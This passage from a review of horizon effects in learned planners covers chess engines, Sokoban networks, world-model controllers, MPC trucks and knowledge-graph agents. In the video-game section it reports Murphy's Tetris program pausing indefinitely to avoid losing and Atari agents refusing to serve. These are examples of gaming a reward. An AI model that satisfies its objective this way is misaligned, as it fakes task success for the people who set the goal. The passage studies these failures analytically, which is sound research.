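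The case also shows that a planner can miss something at a depth it is able to reach. Berliner could say exactly where his program's horizon lay, but Leela, like MuZero, searches some lines more deeply than others, and it could reach the mate once its search was in the right part of the tree. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network, before any tree search begins, which makes its horizon even harder to locate.

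Stockfish solved the repaired puzzle in 24 minutes after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. It took that long because it searches low-ranked moves less deeply, and it probably ranked a move that leaves White with less material near the bottom. In the original puzzle, the winning move wasn't among Stockfish's top five at a nominal depth of 30 ply, but at 39 ply Stockfish scored it at almost +4. Stockfish eventually reached the winning line because its search was less selective than Leela's.

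Maharaj and colleagues estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, by the standard that engine tournaments use to make matches fair, so weak hardware doesn't explain its failure. Leela's selective search was efficient only when it started from the right first move. Once both engines were given that move, Leela found the mate after searching about a hundredth as many positions as Stockfish, which needed about 500 million.

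A single puzzle, especially one famous for its difficulty, can't establish which kind of engine is better at finding deep wins. The results also come from the 2021 versions of the engines. Maharaj and colleagues expected more self-play, training on forced mates or better selection of lines to help Leela. Any of these could change the result without removing the general weakness.

### Pausing and stalling in video games

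Tom Murphy's program for old Nintendo games may have produced the best-known example of an artificial player avoiding defeat by doing nothing. Murphy described it in his 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*. The program first analyzed a recording of a person playing to find which numbers in the game's memory tended to go up. It then tried sequences of button presses in an emulator and chose ones that made those numbers rise. It counts as a learned planner because its scoring came from data, although the emulator gave it an exact model of the game.

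In Tetris, where the player fits falling pieces together to clear rows, the program stacked the pieces badly. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

The pause doesn't meet Berliner's conditions for the negative horizon effect, though it looks like an extreme case of it. The program did avoid the loss, since a paused game never ends, and it gave up very little because the game was about to end. If the score only reflects numbers in memory, leaving them unchanged is better than letting the game finish. Murphy wanted a program that played Tetris well, but he had given it a goal that pausing satisfied.

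The short-sighted play came earlier, when the program built a stack it couldn't clear. The search may have missed the consequences because it ended before the bad stacking did any damage. The score may equally have ignored gaps between the pieces, in which case searching further might not have helped much. The final pause is consistent with both explanations.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning on Atari games can stall too. In Tennis, the agent receives +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. Some agents learn to hold the ball when it is their turn to serve, so that play never resumes. An agent that wins a share *p* of its points earns an average of

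$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

per point. If it wins 30% of them, it loses 0.4 per point by playing on and nothing by refusing to serve. For a player that weak, stalling is the best choice the reward offers. Discounting can favour stalling as well, even when the agent will eventually have to play the point. And since researchers usually cut off an Atari game after a fixed time, a long enough stall can turn a postponed loss into one that never happens.

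Many of these agents don't search. They choose the action with the highest learned value, so they have no search horizon to push a loss past. Their stalling more likely comes from the reward or a failure to learn than from a planning horizon.

Stalling becomes an error if the agent would win most of the points it played. An agent that could win 80% of them gives up an average reward of 0.6 per point by holding the ball. If it delays serving because its value function overrates the position before the serve, the error is a postponed gain. If it delays because it has never learned how well it could play, the cause is inadequate exploration, much as it was for the planner that always took a gain of 1 and never discovered the gain of 5.

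The same reasoning applies to an agent that hides in a safe corner to protect its last life. Losing a life in an Atari game often doesn't lower the score, and matters only because the agent can't collect points afterwards. Hiding makes sense only if safer opportunities to score will come, because otherwise the agent is protecting future points that it never collects.

The stall looks the same on video in all these cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter could make the agent serve, or leave the corner, many times and compare its average return with what it gets by waiting. If playing on gives a lower return, the reward and the agent's current skill are enough to explain the stall. If it gives a higher return, the agent is making a mistake, and the experimenter can then investigate whether its search, its value estimates or its training is responsible.

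## Experiments on networks that plan internally

Researchers with access to a trained network, and not only a record of its moves, can give it extra time to compute, read out its plan, and edit the plan to see whether the agent's actions change. They have done all of this with a network that plays Sokoban, and some of it with the network inside the chess engine Leela.

### The Sokoban network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the original network with ordinary reinforcement learning. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of the easier test levels. Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there.

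The agent gets 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gets 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent with a step penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.97, and ended each test level after 120 steps. Without discounting, an agent that finishes a four-box level in 30 steps scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An agent that places three boxes and traps the fourth can't finish, so it continues until the time limit and scores 3 − 12 = −9.

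The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action. It keeps its internal state from one step to the next, so it can keep improving a plan while it acts. This lets an experimenter add thinking steps, in which the network receives the same picture again and its chosen action has no effect. These steps are the closest equivalent in this design to a search-depth setting. Guez and colleagues forced up to ten of them at the start of a level and found that the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

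### Reading and editing the plan

Bush and colleagues read out the network's plan with a classifier that predicts which way a box will next leave each square. The predictions for the whole board usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. A classifier given only the picture of the level did far worse, so the network must have worked out much of this information itself.

A classifier can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan in 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long path, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one, so they changed the activations to represent the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long path 98.8% of the time and pushed the box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Edits based on untrained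 classifiers succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits in hard standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in about 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The gap arose partly because the agent often would not push a box somewhere it would get stuck.

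*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained how the network builds these plans. Certain channels, each holding one number per square, store the planned movements, and each of these channels covers one direction. The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets, then extends them by a few squares on each pass through its layers. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

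The earlier study had found no sign that the network compares plans, but the network does choose between competing routes. However, the strength of a route doesn't measure its predicted reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this strength is not based on the step penalty or the length of the route. The network still tends to take shorter routes because they are usually the first to connect a box to a target.

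### A reward taken too early

Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. Without them, the agent failed some levels that it otherwise solved. In those failed attempts, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than its average across all levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that it was taking an easy first reward before it had a complete solution, which sometimes made the level unsolvable.

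With the extra time, the agent solved 6.87% of all levels after previously failing them, and failed 2.23% after previously solving them. It had originally failed about 23% of levels, so it solved roughly three in ten of its earlier failures. Some of these new successes may be luck. If the new failures come from chance changes in play, and chance produces about as many new successes as new failures, then about a third of the new successes have nothing to do with better planning.

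Discounting doesn't justify the early push. Delaying a reward of 1 by four steps lowers its discounted value by about 0.11, and the four steps reduce the return by at most another 0.4. The bonus for finishing has a discounted value of about 1.6 even if it is 60 steps away.

This is Berliner's positive effect in the strict sense only if the gain would have remained available and been worth more later. In a solvable level, the reward of 1 always remains available, because a solution puts every box on a target, and an agent that waits can collect the bonus as well. It is uncertain, though, whether taking the early reward made the level unsolvable.

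In one published case, the agent's mistake was moving boxes in the wrong order, which is closer to missing a consequence than to taking a gain too early. Without thinking steps, it first pushed one box a single square to the right, which earned nothing, and then blocked a second box while trying to bring a third to its target. With thinking steps, it moved the third box first and left enough room for the others. Taufeeque and colleagues report average timings and a few examples, so we don't know how many of the levels the agent solved only with thinking steps were like this one.

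Bush and colleagues built levels that test the strict form much more directly. A corridor has one entrance, with a target on the entrance square and a box beside it. Another box and target are at the far end. The agent starts next to the first box and can push it onto the entrance target in one move. This earns a reward of 1 but seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. If it pushes the first box aside instead, it can put the far box on its target and then place the first one. It still gets the reward of 1 for the first box, plus another 1 for the far box and the bonus of 10.

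This has the structure of Berliner's endgame, in which White should make a quiet bishop move before advancing the pawn. The agent often took the early reward, and it needed more time to avoid doing so when the corridor was longer:

| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each length had 80 levels. The table implies that each thinking step was enough for about four more squares of corridor, which is the pattern a horizon should produce.

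On some of the longest levels, Bush and colleagues read out the agent's plans as they changed. At first, the agent planned to push the box straight onto the entrance target. Over the following thinking steps, a planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan and pushed the box aside.

These levels are the best example of a strict positive effect in a learned planner, at least in terms of behaviour. The experimenters designed them to tempt the agent, so they don't show how often the effect happens. The medium-difficulty levels suggest that it is fairly uncommon. Even if every rescued level involved a premature gain, that would be about 7% of all levels, although some levels that the agent still failed could involve one too.

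The cause may be different from the one Berliner described. His program compared two scores, and its score for waiting was too low. The Sokoban network also estimates future reward, but uses that estimate only in training, so correcting it afterwards wouldn't change the agent's moves. The later study suggests a simpler explanation. The route from a nearby box to a nearby target is complete almost immediately, while the route through the corridor is still growing, and the agent has to act before the second route can interfere with the first. This is an inference, because Taufeeque and colleagues didn't apply their account to these failures, though they did use the same insight to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

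If this explanation is right, the network has a horizon that moves outwards as it computes, and the agent makes the mistake when it acts too soon. Looking further ahead fixes the problem, as it would for Berliner's program.

### Pacing

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They concluded that the agent was usually gaining time to compute.

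The best evidence that the agent walks in cycles to gain thinking time is that six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When individual cycles were replaced with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made exactly the same moves as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of the levels.

The plans also improved faster during the cycles. On hard levels, plans at the start of a cycle scored about 51 out of 100 on a standard measure of how accurately they predicted the agent's later moves, against 68 at comparable moments outside cycles. Plans then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The two distributions overlap, so some cycles may be accidental.

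In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in a loop. The total time it spent standing still and looping stayed about the same. We would expect this if the agent needs a certain amount of time and takes it in whichever way is penalized least.

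Pacing can easily increase the agent's expected reward. A four-step loop reduces the reward by 0.4, so if we leave out discounting and count only the bonus of 10 for finishing the level, the loop is worthwhile when it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. If the loop is worthwhile and the agent can't yet take the gain safely because it has no working plan, the loop is neither a postponed gain nor a negative horizon effect. An observer might still mistake it for the first, or for the second if the agent was about to get into trouble.

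The evidence is too weak to say that the agent decides to stop and think. A classifier that used the network's activations to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did only somewhat better than always guessing "yes". Training may simply have favoured walking around when the plan is incomplete. Some detours also look wasteful. In one level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back, and went left.

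### Cycling when the level is lost

The agent also walks in cycles after it has made a level unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues left many of these late cycles out of their retraining experiment because the number of cycles depends mostly on the time limit.

These loops don't fit either of Berliner's effects. The agent has already lost the bonus, so there is nothing left to delay. It loses 0.1 per step whatever it does, and it can't end the level early. Walking in circles is a mistake only if the agent could still push another box onto a target for a reward of 1. Someone who watched only the end of the level might think the agent was stalling to avoid a loss, but the actual mistake came many steps earlier.

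A different loop can occur while the level is still solvable. In one example, the agent pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off again, and puts a second box on the same target, then repeats this indefinitely. Each round earns and loses the same rewards, while the step penalties add up. The cause seems to be a conflict between two plans that use the same target, although the result resembles endless postponement because the agent never gets the bonus. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this conflict to a known weakness of planners that handle subgoals separately, and report that the network usually resolves such conflicts.

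### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela still plays strongly with its tree search switched off, choosing the move its network ranks highest after a single pass through its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the network considers future moves internally.

The experimenters selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version failed. The network processes the 64 squares separately at first and then exchanges information between them, so they could interfere with one square at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle, replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move.

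As expected, the altered square mattered in the early layers and the destination of the first move in the late ones. In the middle layers, the most important square was often the destination of the third ply, which is the player's move after the opponent's reply. Interfering with that square had an effect large enough, on average, to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Interfering with the most important of the remaining squares had a much smaller effect.

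Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the destination of the third ply back to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting one of its connections to zero lowered the probability of the right move from 50% to about 18% or less. A simple classifier predicted the third ply from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Because the researchers chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, the results show that the network uses it in some difficult positions, but not that it does so in every position.

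*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to the fifth and seventh ply. The network's activations contained information about moves at both depths, though the signal at the seventh was weak and appears to be near the limit of its look-ahead. Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the kind of position, such as whether the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, so no single depth can be called its horizon.

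### When the last layers override the right move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move this network would have chosen if its calculation had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final output was a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles. They found that when the network misses a winning combination, the cause is often something other than a failure to look far enough ahead.

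The dataset contains 8,648 puzzles, chosen by nearly the same rules that Jenner and colleagues used. The network also had to be able to play the rest of the solution once the earlier moves had been made for it. Nearly half of the puzzles (45.6%) end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the player.

The look-ahead was working in these positions. The destination of the third ply again had an unusually large effect, and the same connection carried information back from it. A classifier could predict the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's separate estimate of who will win was more favorable after the right move than after the move it chose. In 63.4%, the network still ranked the right move first just before the last stage of processing.

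About 87% of the solutions that the network rejected involve a sacrifice, and 77% start with a check. The network chose a quiet move instead 68% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues think that it had learned a general preference for safe play, which is right in most games but wrong in these positions.

To test this, they adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Random adjustments helped much less.

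The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't show that the adjustment only undid the override. The adjusted network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive play, so making any network less cautious might help it solve them. The adjusted network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that the original network had solved.

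The last layer is useful overall. In a tournament where each player used the moves preferred at one layer, the second-to-last layer earned a rating of 1670 and the full network earned 2268. Removing the last layer would bring back some brilliant sacrifices but make the network a much weaker player.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training targets favored the wrong moves. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its own tree search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. The search spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the right move. The network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did.

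When Leela's network refused a sacrifice that leads to checkmate, it had already looked far enough ahead to find the solution. The refusal therefore isn't a failure of horizon, although it resembles one in avoiding a small loss now and missing a much larger gain later. It isn't a premature gain either, since the replacement was usually a quiet move. In Berliner's trapped-bishop position, the program also ignores something it has already discovered, but there a diversion hides the discovery. Leela's network ranked another move above the right one without any such diversion, while the right move was still available to it.

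The usual test for a horizon effect, adding search to see whether the mistake disappears, would be misleading here. With enough tree search, the complete engine solves forgotten puzzles, although it needs more search than it would if it took its suggestions from the second-to-last layer. Someone who only varied the amount of search could easily conclude that the network hadn't looked far enough ahead. Plaskett's puzzle is a different case, because its checkmate is far deeper than anything researchers have found inside the network.

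## Experiments on controllers that plan through a learned world model

The designers of a world-model controller set its plan length, whereas researchers had to look for a horizon inside the Sokoban and Leela networks. Bansal and colleagues kept the plan length fixed and varied how much of each plan their controller, LePlanner, carried out before planning again. When it replanned frequently, LePlanner often approached its goal without reaching it.

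### How LePlanner makes a plan

LePlanner uses a world model that other researchers had trained on recordings of each task. Its encoder turns a camera image into 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates how those numbers will change after a block of five actions. Bansal and colleagues kept the model frozen during their own training.

The controller receives the last three images and an image of the goal. It proposes a plan of five blocks, or 25 actions, and the predictor predicts the result of each block. The controller then revises the plan three times using these predictions. This takes 20 predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method, a standard search that samples thousands of plans and progressively concentrates on the best.

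For each training example, Bansal and colleagues took a moment from a recording and used an image from one to five blocks later as the goal. The controller made a plan, and they measured the distance *d*<sub>j</sub> between the predicted state after block *j* and the goal. The original loss, which training minimized, was mainly *d*<sub>5</sub>, the distance after the last block, plus a small term for the path.

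Training backpropagated this loss through the frozen predictor and adjusted the controller to lower it. The controller never collects a reward from its environment, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The controller also has no value function.

### Why frequent replanning made it worse

In the PushT task, the controller must push a T-shaped object to within 20 pixels and 20 degrees of a target position. Bansal and colleagues ran 50 episodes with goals 25 actions away and allowed 50 actions for each. The controller succeeded in 88% of episodes when it carried out whole plans, but in 52% when it replanned after every block of actions.

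Frequent replanning should have helped, so Bansal and colleagues suspected a bug and checked six possible explanations. Across three random seeds, the success rates were 52%, 64% and 42% when the planner replanned frequently, and 88%, 90% and 86% when it carried out whole plans. Allowing 100 or 200 actions made no difference.

They concluded that replanning kept resetting the deadline. The loss had trained the controller to be at the goal after the fifth block of its plan. The controller reaches that block if it carries out the whole plan, but each time it replans after one block, the fifth block moves one block later. They call this "horizon-reset procrastination".

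They compared two plans for a goal only one block away. These are the predicted distances:

| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

The plans are equally good when only the last block is scored. On held-out data, the controller's plans came closest to the goal at block 5, however near the goal was. The loss allowed this but didn't require it. The controller may have learned to arrive at block 5 every time because that works for every goal in the training data, including those that need all five blocks.

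"Procrastination" may suggest that the controller did little at first, but the first block of its plans contained the largest actions. It moved straight away and then covered only part of the remaining distance before each new plan. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the distance *D* before and after each replan:

$$D_{n+1}=cD_n+b$$

With *c* below 1, the distance settles at the point where another replan leaves it unchanged:

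$$D^*=\frac{b}{1-c}$$

For the original controller, *c* was 0.579 and *b* was 0.041, so *D*\* was about 0.097. From a starting distance of 0.491, the formula gives 0.325 after one block, 0.229 after two and 0.099 after ten, when the 50 actions run out. By then the controller is almost as close as it will get, which explains why more time didn't help.

The fit describes typical behaviour, and about half of the episodes succeeded. It also measures distance in the world model's units, which Bansal and colleagues had no direct way to convert to pixels. They inferred from the success rates that 0.097 lies outside the 20-pixel tolerance.

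### Scoring arrival when it is due

The recordings show how many blocks separate each starting image from its goal. Bansal and colleagues called this number *q* and scored the distance after block *q* instead of always using block 5:

$$\text{loss}=d_q+0.5\times\text{average of }d_{q+1},\dots,d_5$$

The added average penalizes the controller for reaching the goal and then drifting away. For the two plans above, *q* is 1, so the late plan now scores 0.106 and the prompt plan 0.022. The controller never receives *q* as an input, so nobody has to supply a deadline when using it.

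| Planner | Replans after every block | Carries out whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| LePlanner, original loss | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, new loss | 94% | 88% |
| Cross-entropy search | 34% | 90% |

The fitted *c* fell to 0.392 and *b* to 0.024, which moved the settling distance from 0.097 to about 0.039.

In further tests, success was about the same with three different weights on the penalty for drifting, and Bansal and colleagues concluded that scoring arrival at *q* was the entire fix. Removing the small path term from the original loss cut success with frequent replanning to 18%. That term had partly hidden the problem by giving the controller some reason to arrive early. Removing a separate penalty that kept planned actions similar to recorded ones barely changed success.

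Each result comes from 50 episodes, so one episode accounts for two percentage points. Bansal and colleagues warn that differences below about eight points shouldn't count as results, so 94% and 88% are effectively tied. The gap between 52% and 88% is 18 episodes, and it appeared with all three seeds. Their headline success rate of 98% is the best of eleven draws of test tasks. The average over those draws was 94.5% with frequent replanning and 87.5% with whole plans. The evidence for the diagnosis comes only from PushT.

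The cross-entropy search had an even larger gap than the original controller. It has no trained policy, so a training loss can't be the direct cause. The same explanation would fit if the search also scored plans only by where they end, but Bansal and colleagues didn't repeat their diagnosis on it.

### A gain put off inside the horizon

LePlanner fails by postponing a gain, which is the reverse of Berliner's positive horizon effect. The failure isn't the negative effect either, because the task contains no loss to delay.

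LePlanner delays because its training loss did not reward arriving sooner. The horizon is not the cause, since a goal one block away is well inside a five-block plan and the controller's own prediction includes the arrival. Unlike the Sokoban agent, which paces while its plan improves, LePlanner gains nothing from the delay.

As in the example of the growing reward, a longer plan wouldn't stop a controller from postponing arrival, but a real deadline should. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes a controller that receives the number of steps remaining along with the goal. Removing the step count lowered success by an average of 42 percentage points across four tasks. But the version without it had trained only on goals one step away, so it may have failed because it had never practised reaching distant ones. The test doesn't show whether it postponed arrival.

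The diagnosis of LePlanner is convincing partly because the plan length stayed fixed while the replanning interval changed. *Rethinking Actions* (2026), a study of another world-model planner, changed both at once. The planner's best success rate fell from 81% to 44% to 19% as plans shrank from 25 steps to 10 to 5. But it always carried out the whole plan before replanning, so either the shorter plans or the more frequent replanning could have caused the drop.

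### When the goal is beyond the plan

A goal beyond the horizon causes a different failure. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on simulated robot-arm tasks. The planners looked five steps ahead and scored each plan by how close it came to a target. To rule out prediction errors as the cause, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps ahead to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%.

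Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the failures to the way plans are scored. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position for a grasp, and within five steps this looks like lost progress. When the target is far away, good and bad plans can also end at similar distances from it. Planning all the way to a distant goal helped, as did supplying nearby intermediate goals.

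If a robot heads straight for the target and then can't grasp the object, the failure is better classified as a missed consequence than as a gain taken too early, because being closer has no value by itself. A score that measured real progress should fix the failure without a longer plan.

The same failure occurs in controllers that involve no learning. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (Msaad and McAllister, 2026) simulates a controller that buys electricity at changing prices and can store it in two batteries. When it planned one day ahead, the controller almost never charged the larger, less efficient battery, and over 24 days it spent 54.6% more than the optimum. When a simple charging rule guided where each one-day plan should end, the excess fell to 5.4%.

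### Changing the horizon with a learned value at its end

Many other controllers add a learned estimate of what follows the plan, which should let them use a short horizon. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, tested this in simulated motorway traffic, with steps of 0.2 seconds and 100 episodes per setting. Lower costs are better:

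| Steps ahead | Crashes without estimate | Crashes with estimate | Cost without estimate | Cost with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0% | 234,519 | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1,769 | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 830 | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 1,259 | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 754 | 1,872 |

With the horizon kept at one step, adding the learned estimate removed every crash, as theory predicts when a missing estimate causes the failure.

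The best horizon is less certain. Hamze and colleagues recommend three steps, but costs varied so much between episodes that the difference between two and three steps could easily be due to chance. When they removed the sensor noise, the cost was 257 with two steps and 1,015 with three. The 1% crash rate at five steps represents a single episode.

Looking further ahead can also do harm if the predictions are poor. Hamze and colleagues tried replacing the learned estimate with a simulation of a fixed driving rule. Extending this simulation from 10 steps to 20 raised the crash rate at every planning horizon, because the simulated traffic behaved differently from the real traffic in the test. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a related problem in learned models. As a model feeds its predictions back into itself, different states can become increasingly alike until the planner can't distinguish their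 outcomes.

An older robot experiment suggests that better value estimates and longer planning horizons can substitute for each other. In *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018) had a simulated robot push one box to a target without displacing others. They first trained a value function on plans from a slower planner, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

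| How the robot chose actions | Success with the first value function | Success with the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| Three steps ahead | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| Six steps ahead | 88.0% | 94.4% |

Improving the estimate at three steps helped about as much as doubling the horizon. However, the planner simulated three possible futures at three steps and six at six steps, so some of the longer horizon's benefit may come from considering more futures.

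*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) compared planning horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps. The agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls, and a planner with a perfect model took over whenever the agent's next action would be unsafe. The one-step version performed much worse than the other two. The nine-step version learned faster than the five-step one, but both reached the same final performance.

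Early in training, one of Banerjee and colleagues' agents spent a long time trying to cross the second wall, then retreated and got stuck before getting through. They attribute such behaviour to an undertrained value function, and it improved greatly with further training. The agent seems to have postponed a gain because its value estimates were poor. A single path isn't enough to confirm this, though, since an agent may have good reason to back away from a moving wall.

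In these experiments, the planning horizon affected training as well as final behaviour, but its effect on learning speed varied. *VIGOR* (2026) reports similar final scores on two tasks with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps, but slower learning at the longer horizons because prediction errors built up. In *Soft MPCritic* (2026), shortening the horizon slowed learning because the controller used an accurate model to train its value function, and a shorter horizon made less use of that model. A five-step version still performed well eventually.

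A cleaner test changes the horizon only after training. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) did this with a robot arm and found that longer horizons improved performance by compensating for errors in the learned values. *TD-M(PC)²* reports that the controller TD-MPC2 greatly overestimates values in tasks with many dimensions, such as controlling humanoid robots. Such overestimates could make a controller postpone a gain, but only if they favour the states in which it waits. The reported errors and poor scores don't show whether that happened.

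### Does any controller delay a crash?

None of these experiments shows a controller giving something up to delay a failure it couldn't avoid. The one-step truck comes closest. It kept its target speed of 25 metres per second until it was close behind a slower vehicle. By then its planner gave braking a large penalty and changing lanes a small one, even if there was another slow vehicle in the next lane.

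Such a lane change resembles one of Berliner's diversions. The reported penalties imply that the one-step truck changed lanes about twice as often per step as the two-step truck. But the one-step truck's crashes were avoidable consequences that its planner missed. The two-step truck braked in time and had no crashes in 100 episodes.

Hamze and colleagues also found that training with a discount factor of 0.995 produced trucks that avoided crashes by slowing almost to a standstill. Trucks trained with a factor of 0.98 drove at about 20 metres per second without crashing in 500 test episodes, so the slow trucks were excessively cautious rather than delaying an unavoidable crash.

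Even a truck that did delay a certain crash might be right to do so by its own scoring. A crash costs 100 million points, and the discount factor is 0.98. Delaying it by one step, a fifth of a second, is therefore worth

$$100{,}000{,}000\times(1-0.98)=2{,}000{,}000$$

points, while a lane change costs 10. Very few delays would therefore leave the controller worse off, as the negative effect requires.

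Most of the robot tasks couldn't show the effect. LePlanner and the planners that Alrasheed and colleagues tested score only the distance to a goal, so they have no separate loss to push past the horizon. A suitable test would start the truck too close to another vehicle to stop, with the neighbouring lanes blocked, and score it without discounting. The truck would be showing the negative horizon effect if it took actions that added penalties and only postponed the crash, and stopped taking them once its estimate included the crash.

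## Experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent has no horizon setting to vary, so Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the rule for choosing each step. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent might follow a "directed by" link from the film to a person and then a "born in" link to a city.

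### Building a trap

In a graph like this, the experimenters can work out exactly where each step leads. The part of the graph they gave the agent always contained a route to the answer, so missing information couldn't cause a failure. For each question, they listed the possible first steps, scored how good each one looked on its own, and measured how far from the answer it left the agent.

A step counted as a trap if its score was among the highest but it left the answer out of reach, or much further away than another available step would have. In the film example, a "filmed in" link might score well because the question asks about a place, even though it leads to the wrong city. Wang and colleagues identified the traps from the graph and the scores, without looking at what any agent chose. They also made sure that each question had another first step from which the agent could reach the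 answer.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a step. Single-step choice takes the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores and follows the best of them. Short look-ahead simulates two steps for each possible link and adds up the same scores. FLARE, their planner, runs 16 simulations of up to three steps before each move. A language model compares the complete simulated routes, and FLARE uses these judgments to value the first step of each route.

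| How the agent chose | Took a trap at the start | Still reached the answer after going wrong | Step at which it first went wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Short look-ahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

Looking two steps ahead cut the trap rate by more than half without any change to the scores. This is good evidence that a short horizon caused many of the errors. FLARE did even better, but it looked further ahead and also judged routes differently, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

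Beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice. Wang and colleagues think that adding up local scores strengthens the preference for routes that merely look relevant. But beam search also answered more questions on the dataset ComplexWebQuestions, averaging 63.3% across several models and agent designs, against 59.8% for single-step choice. A typical question in that dataset needs two to four steps, and keeping eight routes may have let beam search reach the answer by another route after a bad start.

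The trap rates can't apply to every question in the datasets. On WebQSP, whose questions mostly need one or two steps, single-step choice picked a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of first errors. At those rates, it could have answered at most 51.4% of all questions correctly, but it answered at least 73.8% correctly with LLaMA 3.1 8B, the small model used for the diagnosis. The trap rates may cover only questions for which a trap existed, or the model may sometimes have answered from memory.

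### Forcing the first step

Wang and colleagues also chose the agents' first step. When that step was correct, the methods performed equally well afterwards, and when it was a trap, every method failed. They give no success rates for these results.

The first result suggests that most of the difference between the methods comes from the opening choice. The second result follows partly from how the experimenters defined a trap, because their definition includes traps that put the answer out of reach, where no method can succeed. The result would be more informative for traps that only made the route longer, which an agent could still recover from. Wang and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately.

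The traps resemble Berliner's positive effect only loosely. The agent prefers something attractive now and does worse later, but a link's high score only estimates how promising the link is, and the agent earns nothing by following it. The correct answer also isn't a better version of something the agent could have taken at the start. In the Sokoban corridor levels, by contrast, the agent earned a real reward for the early box, and that reward would still have been available later. The traps are therefore cases of missed consequences, like the junctions in the same paper's worst-case analysis.

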